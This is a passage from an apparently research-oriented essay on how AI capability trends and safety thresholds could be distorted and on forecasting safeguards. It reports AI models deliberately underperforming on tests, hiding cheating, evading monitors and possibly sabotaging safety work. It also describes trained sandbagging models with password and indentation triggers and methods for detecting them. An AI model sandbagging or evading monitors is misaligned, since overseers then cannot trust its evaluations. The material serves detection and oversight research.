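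The slope could also flatten without any model planning to shape the long-term trend. Suppose a model fails whenever it recognises a test. With the steepness of METR's original curve, recognising 10% of tasks would cut the model's 50% time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, and recognising 40% would cut it by about 2.7. If it recognised more than 50%, it would have no 50% time horizon, because it would fail most tasks of any length. If each new model recognised more tests than the last, measured progress would slow.

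Refusals can lower a model's scores just as deliberate underperformance does, but they are an innocent explanation for a low score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards made outside test results for Claude Fable 5 harder to interpret. When the safeguards flagged a question, most evaluators got a refusal. They could score it as a failure or retry the question on the older Claude Opus 4.8, and either choice could understate Fable 5's ability. In some tests of dual-use knowledge reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on the model's ability.

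Scores can also plateau without sandbagging, when a test runs out of hard tasks. That plateau appears at the top of the test's range, while a sandbagging plateau appears just below the policy limit. If evaluators gave models a different limit, only the sandbagging plateau should move.

### Whether models recognise tests

To distort a trend for years, models would have to recognise tests, have some reason to score low, and keep their scores plausible. Later models would have to do the same, and so would other companies' models if the trend covered the whole field.

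Of these conditions, recognising tests is the one models most likely meet. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which models were good at judging whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Summerfield and colleagues object that classifying someone else's transcript is different from a model recognising that it is being tested itself.

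Later evidence is more direct but harder to interpret. In an automated audit, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to Mythos Preview refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. The clear cases came mainly from scenarios that were extreme or that hinted at a test, for example because the model was told that evaluators were assessing it for sandbagging.

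In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight reasoning models on more than 1,000 scenarios covering deception, reward hacking, gaming of evaluations and other risks. The models showed risky behaviour in 14% to 73% of cases, and newer generations did much better than older ones. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. But the newer models may simply behave better, and these overall rates don't measure sandbagging on its own.

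Capability tests are probably easier to recognise than these scenarios, because many use well-known questions and fixed answer formats. But recognising a test doesn't lower a model's score by itself, since the model could just as well try harder.

### Instructed, trained and unprompted underperformance

Researchers first demonstrated sandbagging in language models in 2024. According to Summerfield and colleagues, van der Weij and colleagues told models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The models got more of the hazardous questions wrong, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that they could do this while preserving their general performance.

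The same year, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research. It also told the model that its developers would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo Research supplied both the goal and the reason to underperform, though it didn't tell the model to do so.

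Apollo Research again found sandbagging in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. When a high score would lead to the removal of capabilities, the model underperformed to keep abilities it could use for a long-term goal, according to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier o3, and the goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was.

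In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for models that would hide misconduct without being told to. They placed 13 open-weight reasoning models in scenarios where misconduct could protect the model from decommissioning or other threats. None reliably concealed its behaviour to avoid oversight. Most either declined to misbehave because it would be dishonest, or misbehaved despite knowing they were being tested. The study did not measure sandbagging directly, but its results are evidence against a widespread tendency to hide goals from evaluators.

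Haroen and colleagues then instructed one of these models, Kimi K2.6, to adopt a goal and conceal it. They gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, sometimes with a note that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note and on none of those without it.

How often Kimi sandbagged depended mostly on whether it believed the note. It sandbagged in about 95% of the runs in which its reasoning treated the note as real, but in only about 6% of those in which it suspected a trick. Haroen and colleagues then trained Kimi on invented documents that made the consequences sound credible. After that, it sandbagged in 96% of all runs with the note and still in none without it. A future model might find such consequences credible without invented documents, because companies publish real rules that attach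 consequences to high scores. But it would also need a goal that those consequences threatened, which the researchers supplied in this experiment.

There is much less evidence on unprompted underperformance. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. The system card for Mythos Preview describes a case that comes closer, in which the model found a way to cheat on a task, considered several submissions and handed in one that looked less suspicious. According to Anthropic, the model's stated motive was to hide its cheating rather than its capability. Anthropic called the pattern concerning and hadn't seen it in earlier models, but those models had found fewer opportunities to cheat.

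Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suspects something similar in GPT-6 Astra. The news outlet Transformer quotes him as "very worried" that the model sabotages its own work on safety-related tasks it dislikes. This is an informed suspicion, not a measured result. None of this evidence shows a model lowering its scores in ordinary capability testing to stay below a threshold.

### Do these studies over-read their results?

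Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that research on scheming, including sandbagging, repeats the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes human language in the 1960s and 1970s. They relied on striking anecdotes and rarely calculated how often the same signs would appear by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs.

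The 2024 sandbagging study compared models told to give wrong answers with models told to give correct ones. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a difference between the two groups may show only that models follow instructions. They make a related objection to studies that give a model conflicting goals. An experimenter could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then let it learn that another is better. Nobody would consider the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between them, even though the experiment would have the same structure as many alarming ones.

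They also object to describing models as "willing" to do harm or as understanding that they are scheming. A model can play many roles, much as an actor can play a gangster, so its behaviour in one invented story is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. They ask for proper control conditions and clearer hypotheses because they take the risk seriously.

Their criticism is strong when a study claims to show what models tend to do, but it matters less for whether evaluators can trust a low score. If a model can follow an instruction to fail a test without being detected, a dishonest developer could give that instruction, even if the model has no goals of its own.

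Later experiments have also adopted better controls. Haroen and colleagues used the same questions with and without the warning. In a separate test of honesty, they found that training on unrelated documents didn't significantly increase misconduct, and that their method correctly found nothing in a model with no known hidden goal. In an auditing exercise run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, investigators weren't told which models were sandbagging, and the models included honest ones with odd habits. These controls address part of the criticism, but they can't show whether a motive to score low would arise if researchers didn't supply one.

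### Control over scores, and over a series of them

Small models are bad at faking ignorance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a method that psychologists developed to detect people who pretend to have memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to four-option questions should get about 25% right by guessing. On 100 questions, a guesser would get 15 or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

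But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* found that Llama-3-8B, a small model, mostly chose answers by their position in the list when told to underperform, rather than avoiding the right answers. On a four-option test with correct answers spread evenly, a model that always picks the third option would score about 25%. That is the same score expected from guessing, so the underperformance would show only in the pattern of answers. A more capable model could also make that pattern look plausible.

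How much models underperform also depends on the type of task. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), prompts designed to make models more aware of being tested increased strategic underperformance. On programming tasks, however, models stated an intention to fail but still wrote correct code. This is mildly reassuring for trend lines based largely on software tasks, but newer models may be better at failing on purpose.

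GPT-6 Astra appears to be more capable of this. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. In the system card, as quoted by Transformer, OpenAI said of covert sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it". The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stresses that the monitoring results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The results are therefore strong evidence that the model can evade monitoring, but only weak evidence about whether it would be motivated to do so.

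Even if models can control their individual scores, a deliberate plateau is more plausible than a deliberately flatter slope. To keep a flatter slope smooth, each model would need to know roughly how much capability its predecessors had hidden. It would also have to fail mostly on longer tasks, since random failures on easy ones would look strange. Models could produce a plateau much more simply by staying below a published limit, because each could aim for the same number without knowing anything about the others.

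A field-wide plateau would also require the leading models of several companies to underperform, because just one leading model performing at its full ability would set a new record. If each of four leading models independently had a 30% chance of hiding its ability, the chance of all four doing so would be less than 1%. Their behaviour might not be independent, since companies use similar training methods and many of the same texts. But even with some correlation, this is probably the least likely of the conditions to be met.

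A trigger based on one company's own models is more exposed to deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's growth-rate trigger, for example, depends on successive Claude models, which share much of their training. If one generation learned to underperform, the next might learn it for the same reason. Rivals' models wouldn't correct the company's index, although a comparison with them might show that the company's progress had slowed unexpectedly.

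### Detecting and removing hidden ability

The most thorough public test of detection methods is the auditing exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained them. The second team first spent 160 person-hours examining the models without training them, then had another 80 hours in which it could train them.

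One sandbagging model, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on nearly every kind of task unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the prompt indented its list of available tools by the usual four spaces instead of two. The password and the two-space indentation let the researchers verify that the models still had the hidden abilities.

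Two of the three honest models had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The third was a copy of the small model that Cedar imitated, padded with layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the investigators classified only Oak correctly. They estimated a more than 90% chance that each honest model was sandbagging, and declared Cedar, which was sandbagging, the only model fit for release. An automated transcript reader flagged one honest model's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to 50%. Once the investigators could train the models, they caught Cedar and cleared one honest model but wrongly changed their verdict on Oak, so they finished with two of the five correct.

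| Method | Results on the sandbagging models | Results on honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading answers and reasoning | Missed Cedar; moderate suspicion of Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Missed Cedar; raised Oak's score by 8 points | Often raised scores as much |
| Reading internal activity with probes | Indicated deception in Cedar but not Oak | Double negatives caused false alarms |
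| Adding noise to the weights | Best accuracy 9% above normal, on average, where models were hiding ability | Not a clear signal: best accuracy also 4% above normal where the same models weren't hiding ability |
| Training on one correct example | Recovered the hidden ability of both | Sometimes raised scores by 10 points or more |

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The investigators trained theirs on the difference between a model told to play an honest character and one told to play a dishonest one. They didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct signal from Cedar. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work that found probes vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

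Adding noise means making small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This normally harms performance, but it can also disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. Taylor and colleagues had earlier found that noise roughly doubled accuracy in models prompted to sandbag. The gain was much smaller in Cedar and Oak, which were trained to sandbag, and this suggests that results on prompted sandbagging overstate how well the method works.

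The investigators had the most success when they repeatedly trained the suspect model on one example of a stronger model solving a task. They ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, and only later analysis showed that it would have exposed Oak. Training Oak on other subjects didn't help because Oak was hiding only one skill, so an evaluator has to train on the same kind of task as the test. This is hard for open-ended research that has no known correct answer.

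Recovering hidden ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding it. False alarms would cause even more trouble in practice, because sandbagging models are probably rare. Suppose one model in 20 sandbags, and a method catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of honest models. Only about 19% of flagged models would be sandbagging. These rates are hypothetical because an exercise with ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of investigators can't provide reliable ones.

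Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tested tasks to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to prove that it exists. Like better tools, this training would distort a trend line if evaluators used it only on their newest models. The training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, while Oak's password raised it by only 13. The training therefore did more than uncover hidden ability.

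The exercise may also make the problem look easier than it would be with a model that had its own goals. Such a model could perform well whenever it recognised training and underperform elsewhere. With reinforcement learning, it could fail so consistently that training rarely found a good answer to reward. But a model that had to work out when and how to sandbag might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. Cedar and Oak did not have to work this out, because they had been trained to sandbag.

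Outsiders who can't train an AI model or see its weights could use the statistical test that Dyer and colleagues built from their mathematical model. It compares how likely a sequence of scores would be from a sandbagging agent with how likely it would be from an agent with almost no dangerous ability. In simulations with 10,000 score sequences from each kind of agent, it separated the two almost perfectly when the ceiling was 500 points over 50 tests. When the ceiling was 100 points and the agent expected even 100 unsupervised steps after release, it was almost useless.

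The strict ceiling all but forces a sandbagging agent to act like an incapable one. But the incapable agent would often fail the test, because it would score 120 points on average over the 50 tests. The method also assumes that the evaluator knows how a sandbagging agent would choose its actions, and an agent that knew about the test could choose them differently. The simulations didn't include an honest model of middling ability, which would be a more realistic comparison for most frontier models.

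Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping models from knowing how strict the limit is or how much freedom they could have after release. This is hard when safety policies are published, because they may end up in training data. A developer could still publish the rule and its consequences but keep the exact limit confidential, so that a model trying to stay just below it would have to guess where it was.

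## Forecasting methods that are harder to mislead

Forecasters can rarely retrain a suspect model or inspect its weights, but they choose what date to assign each model, which curves to fit and which numbers to compare. These choices determine how much a few shifted data points can distort their forecasts.

### Dating models by when training finished

Plotting each model at the date its developer finished it removes most of the effect of a delayed release. Suppose the developer in the earlier eight-model example releases only the last model late, by three months. The delay doesn't change a trend fitted to completion dates, but it lowers the slope of a trend fitted to release dates from 3.0 to 2.74 doublings a year and moves the predicted crossing almost three months later.

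Developers would have to disclose completion dates, and "finished" is vague. Pretraining can end months before a model is useful, so a company could still choose whichever date suited it. The first day of wide internal use is probably the best choice, because many employees know when it was and the company can use the model in its own research from then on. Completion dates don't help with models that outsiders never hear about.

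A series also needs to use the same kind of date for every model. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham plotted OpenAI's pretraining losses by release date and left the unreleased November model out of their fit. If they had added it at its November date, the recent fall in loss would have looked steeper just because that model was the only one plotted without a release delay.

### Forecasting the internal frontier as a range

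When companies keep secret the dates they finish training models, a forecaster can start from the best public model and add a range for how far ahead internal models may be. Faisal estimates that recent models have a time horizon of about 40 hours of human work, doubling every 3.6 months. If internal models are one to six months ahead, the best of them has a time horizon of roughly 48 to 127 hours.

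That wide range is realistic, though inconvenient for an official who wants one number. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss 0.029 lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from the same month. That gap equals about two months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace, or 16 months at its earlier pace.

Forecasters can't assume the gap between a developer's internal and public models is zero just because the developer has recently released one. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts include internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scored well above Fable 5.2, which the company released that month. Late disclosures like these let forecasters check whether their earlier ranges were wide enough. A range based on general capability can still miss a specialised research model, as the low index score of Anthropic's Model 2 suggests.

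### Refitting without each model and with every break date

Leaving out one model at a time shows whether a trend depends on a single score. Suppose someone lowers the last score in the eight-model example by one doubling. The slope is 3.0 doublings a year without that model, but between 2.56 and 2.67 when any other model is left out instead.

Gradual lowering is harder to catch by removing one model at a time. If the last three scores are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 doublings too low, the full fit gives a slope of 2.19, and removing the last model raises it only to 2.43. To correct the slope, the analyst would have to remove all three models, and the slope fitted to the remaining five would be less certain. Removing all of one company's models is also useful, since one developer's choices can affect all of them.

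nostalgebraist did something similar by fitting each company separately. The industry's acceleration in 2024 turned out to be mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year. A reader of the combined chart could easily have attributed one company's change of method to the whole field.

Trying every break date can help distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace, because the two leave different patterns in the slope ratio. If a jump adds five months' worth of ordinary progress, the ratio falls as the break date moves back. By the earlier formula, it is 3.5 with the break two months ago, 2 at five months and 1.5 at ten months. If instead the pace of progress doubled a year ago, after two years at the old pace, the ratio rises as the break date moves back. It is about 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 at the same three dates, with each slope measured between the ends of its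 period.

Testing many possible break dates takes little computing time, but it creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If an analyst tried ten independent break dates and each had a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The chance would be lower in practice because neighbouring break dates share most of their data, but the analyst still has to account for having tried several dates and publish all the results.

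The Mythos Preview episode shows what can happen without such checks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated what would follow if that one jump meant that time horizons now doubled every month. Starting from 87 hours, the horizon would exceed 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or over five years of full-time work. The post rightly called this unlikely. The November figure, about a working week, is lower by a factor of nearly 280.

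### Testing curves on scores they haven't seen

A curve that fits past data well can still predict badly. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data, measured its error on the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It decided in advance that the main test would be the error over the following six months. To check whether the winner depended on a single data point, it also reran the comparison with observations dropped one at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the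 overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit those three measures best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the comparison is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it is for any exact growth rate.

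WeirdML was the exception. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real break.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. In one, it interpolated daily values between record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The consistent results make it hard to attribute the acceleration to one odd score or to frequent releases.

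Testing a curve by how well it predicts the next published score doesn't rule out biased scores. If companies train a little more for the tests every year, the next score will be biased in a predictable way, so a curve can still predict it accurately. The three measures that show acceleration all focus on programming and maths, where software can grade the answers and companies have explicitly targeted improvement.

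Fithian applied the same approach to converting test results into time horizons. The re-estimated horizons predicted withheld results better under proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give forecasters their best expected score when they report their true probabilities. This approach guards against a badly chosen conversion between human time and difficulty, but it doesn't show whether a model deliberately underperformed.

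### Fixing the rule before the data arrive

A written rule limits what people can choose after seeing a result. It should specify the index, the models that count, the baseline period, how to choose a break in the trend, and what happens when the estimate is uncertain. Writing the rule early makes it less flexible, because tests go out of date and a rule written for one training method may work poorly for the next. An amendment procedure helps if it requires recalculating old results after every change.

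Anthropic fixed parts of its growth-rate trigger in advance, including the doubling and the baseline period. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

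The disagreement continued in November, when Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed it, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Fixing the multiple in advance prevented anyone from quietly changing it to three, but it didn't settle how to measure the pace or how much uncertainty to tolerate.

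### How published forecasts fared

The best test of forecasting advice is whether forecasts came true. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI risk. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly accurate.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
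| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, partly because many of those who explained their forecasts expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which could invite scrutiny. Companies reported them anyway. Epoch AI thinks the same assumption may have played a small part when forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which it did. Discounting published scores on a general suspicion of manipulation can therefore introduce a new error, so forecasters need evidence about the particular test or company first.

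In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by December. That soon looked too low. METR measured at least 16 hours for a model it tested in March, and in the same month Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. By November, the best public models were at about a working week, near the top of Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours. METR changed its task suite that month, so neither forecast can be scored cleanly. Forecasters who tie a prediction to a named test should also say what counts as the result if the test is replaced.

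Cotra also made ten less numerical forecasts, such as whether AI could organise a children's party or solve the hardest problem at a mathematics olympiad. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by mid-August AI was far ahead of the forecasts in maths and about on track in video and logistics. Overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected. These tasks are a useful cross-check because companies are unlikely to train models for one person's list of tasks. However, the scoring is subjective, and Cotra's two AI assistants disagreed about whether some milestones had been met.

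Most other forecasts from 2025 also underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most members of one forecasting panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the score was 94% by September. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because Todd was unsure whether the faster trend would last.

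Over one year, a seven-month doubling time gives 1.7 doublings and a 3.5-month doubling time gives 3.4. A forecaster who hedges this way, predicting the midpoint, will be almost 0.9 doublings too low if the fast trend continues. A company would have to understate its newest model's score by nearly half to produce an equally large error. *METR Time Horizons* made a similar forecast in early 2026, when its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The published doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November.

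Some forecasters instead overestimated progress. The scenario AI 2027, published in 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best result was 74.5%. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario's writers found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. None of these track records shows a clear effect of deliberate distortion, but ordinary uncertainty about the trend was large enough to hide one.

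### Private tests and public ones

Keeping benchmark questions private makes it harder to train for them. The best open-weight models are roughly 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which gives some idea of how much privacy matters.

These figures come from about 110 data points on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Each data point is the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI found that the lag on the ECI has averaged four months since January 2026, which is at the short end of the public range.

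The obvious suspicion is that open-model developers train for public tests. They may well do so, but there are innocent explanations for at least part of the difference:

- Benchmark questions spread across the web, and a developer can fail to filter them out of its training data without meaning to use them.
- To keep private questions private, evaluators often run Chinese open models through other companies' servers, and faults on those servers can lower the scores.
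- Closed developers have had some exposure to a few of the "private" tests, which may raise their own scores.
- All three benchmarks in the reasoning category, where the gap is largest, are private, so the type of task may explain some of it.

The comparison is also weak evidence of whether the leading closed companies train for public tests, because the gap wouldn't change if both groups gained equally from doing so. A better check would track one company's successive models on a public and a private test of the same skill. If scores rose steadily faster on the public test, training for that test would be one likely cause.

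Private tests also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and running a test on a developer's own servers gives that developer the questions. The protection also depends on who holds the questions. Anthropic's unpublished benchmarks, for example, are less likely to leak into other companies' training data, but Anthropic still knows what they contain.

### Checking scores against compute and older models

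Capability usually comes from measurable inputs, so a forecaster can check whether a model's score is plausible given those inputs. *METR Time Horizons* notes that training compute and time horizons both historically grew by a factor of three to four each year. When horizons began growing about tenfold a year, the mismatch needed an explanation, and heavier use of reinforcement learning was a plausible one. Forecasters would also need an explanation if a company suddenly reported much lower scores while its computing budget kept growing.

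This check works only for large discrepancies. Epoch AI's data include an estimate of $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ training operations for Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, and a more speculative estimate of $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Grok 4 therefore had about 86 times as much compute but scored slightly lower on the ECI, at 147.4 compared with Kimi's 148.2. An analyst who trusted compute alone would have suspected that Grok 4 was hiding its ability or that Kimi's score was inflated, but six months of better methods may explain much of the difference.

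Pretraining loss can also raise false alarms when used as an input check. Lorica points out that it would have done so for o3, which scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. An honest score can look suspicious, too, if the input estimate is wrong. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that outsiders overestimated its training compute.

Retesting old models helps separate improvements in the models from changes in elicitation. Suppose an old model has a four-hour horizon with old tools and a new model has a ten-hour horizon with new tools, an apparent gain of 1.3 doublings. If the old model reaches five hours with the new tools, the models themselves account for only one doubling. If the new model reaches seven hours with the old tools, they account for 0.8. Testing all four combinations gives a range for the models' contribution and shows how much the new model benefits from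 its tools.

Retesting is expensive, since METR runs about a thousand attempts per model. Companies also retire old models, which evaluators then can't retest unless the companies give them continued access. Selective retesting can itself distort the trend, because raising only the score at the break date lowers the slope ratio. Retesting has to cover the whole series, or at least a sample that the evaluator picks before seeing any new results.

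### Looking for scores just below a limit

If companies or models deliberately keep results under a threshold, too many scores should fall just below it and too few just above. Company profits showed the opposite pattern, clustering just above zero. To test for this manipulation, an analyst can count the models in two narrow bands of equal width, one on each side of the threshold. Without manipulation, and if the distribution of scores is smooth, about half of the models counted should fall in the lower band.

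There are rarely enough models to detect bunching just below a threshold. Suppose a third of the models that belong just above the threshold end up just below it, so that the lower band holds two thirds of the total. If the two bands contain ten models, the analyst needs at least nine in the lower band to have much confidence that the imbalance isn't luck. This level of distortion would produce that result only about 10% of the time. To detect the distortion 80% of the time, the analyst would need around 54 models.

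There is more data on compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that at least eight models were trained with between $4.0$ and $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. This cluster probably has little to do with European law. The models used only about half of what the threshold allows, and a company trying to evade the threshold would presumably go much closer to it. Seven of the eight are from Chinese companies, which have had limited access to advanced chips and often build models of similar size.

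Anthropic's figure of 1.97, just under a limit of two, is a reason to check that calculation, but a single estimate can't show clustering. Clustering is easier to interpret when the threshold is public rather than confidential, because an evaluator could compare results from before and after the limit became known. If a cluster appeared only afterwards, ordinary explanations such as common model sizes would be less convincing. However, publishing the exact limit gives companies and models a target to stay below.

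### Many series from one company

Combining several measures is supposed to cancel out their separate errors. How well this works depends on how much the errors have in common. If $k$ measures each have an error of typical size $\sigma$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average of the measures has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging four measures halves the error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, even a hundred measures would reduce it by about 10%.

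Results that depend on one company's cooperation can be highly correlated. The company decides which model outside evaluators see, which data they receive and what they can publish. If it provides a weaker version of an unreleased model, an internal index, a staff survey and an outside evaluation can all be wrong together, even though they look like three separate sources. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers could therefore see that there were many kinds of evidence but could not check whether they were independent.

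Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue and coding uplift to their forecasting model. They had used METR's time horizon to predict when AI would automate coding, but nobody knows what horizon that would require. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the doubling time of (uplift − 1).

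Revenue is useful because its errors have different causes from those of the other measures. Customers have to pay, accountants check the totals, and reporting false figures can bring penalties under securities law. However, revenue doesn't capture unreleased models, and a price cut can lower it while capability rises. Coding uplift is a more direct measure of automated research, but much of the evidence comes from employees' own estimates. Revenue therefore adds the most independent evidence of the three measures, although forecasters favour coding uplift.

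A good combination of methods would include, at every stage, evidence the company doesn't control: tests that outsiders wrote and ran on public models, estimates of chips and electricity, revenue from audited accounts, and perhaps results from open-weight models that anyone can repeat. When these sources disagree, averaging them right away loses information. For example, the mismatch between OpenAI's loss and METR's capability index led METR staff to a specific hypothesis about how models use extra reasoning.

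### Error bars and delayed triggers

Accurate error bars protect against false alarms, such as treating a noisy result from one model as evidence of a fourfold acceleration. They can also delay a trigger if the rule requires proof. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

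Suppose future estimates have the same proportional uncertainty and a safeguard takes effect at twice the earlier pace. The date depends heavily on what the rule requires:

| Rule | Central estimate needed |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 2 | About 3.0 |
| The central estimate is above 2 | 2.0 |
| There is at least a 25% chance that the pace is above 2 | About 1.7 |
| The interval doesn't rule out 2 | About 1.3 |

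Under the first rule, the rate of progress would have to triple before anyone acted on a doubling. Waiting for better data is also slow. If the true ratio were 2.5 and the uncertainty came mainly from the slope after the break, a year of data from steady releases would have to grow to about a year and a half before the whole interval was above 2. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would more than triple during those extra six months.

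The first rule also gives a company a reason to keep its measurements vague. Fewer tests and older data widen the interval and make a crossing harder to prove. The last rule gives the company a reason to measure well, because it has to show that it is below the limit. OpenAI acted on this principle in August, when it restricted its own work on Astra before confirming the danger.

Acting on any chance of crossing the threshold of 2 would cause frequent false alarms, so the response should match the strength of the evidence. A 25% chance of a crossing could require more testing and preparation, and a more likely crossing could trigger full safeguards. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in human task times widens the intervals for time horizons by 14%. Under a rule that requires proof, even this honest improvement to the statistics would delay action slightly, unless the rule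 allowed for it.

| Practice | Distortion it catches | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date models by completion | Delayed releases and sudden clearing of a backlog | Developers must reveal dates | Models that stay secret |
| Give a range for the internal frontier | False confidence that public models are the best | Wide forecasts | Specialised internal models |
| Leave out each model or company | Trends that depend on one score or developer | Fewer data for each fit | Gradual changes across the field |
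| Try every break date | A convenient break and one-off jumps | More chances of a false alarm | Bias that grows steadily |
| Test curves on unseen scores | A curve chosen to fit past data | A long record | Bias that continues into the new scores |
| Fix the rule in advance | Changing the baseline or limit after seeing results | Less flexibility when tests change | Vague terms and distorted inputs |
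| Combine series with different owners | Distortion of one measure | Measures can be hard to compare | Errors that every series shares |
| Keep test sets private | Training on known questions | Outsiders can't check the questions | Training on similar tasks, and misuse by the test's owner |
| Compare scores with compute | Large unexplained jumps or shortfalls | Reliable input data | Better algorithms and small distortions |
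| Retest old models | Progress that comes from better tools | Many extra runs and access to retired models | Poor elicitation of every model |
| Look for clusters below a limit | Repeated efforts to stay under it | Dozens of models near the limit | Single cases and models kept far below it |

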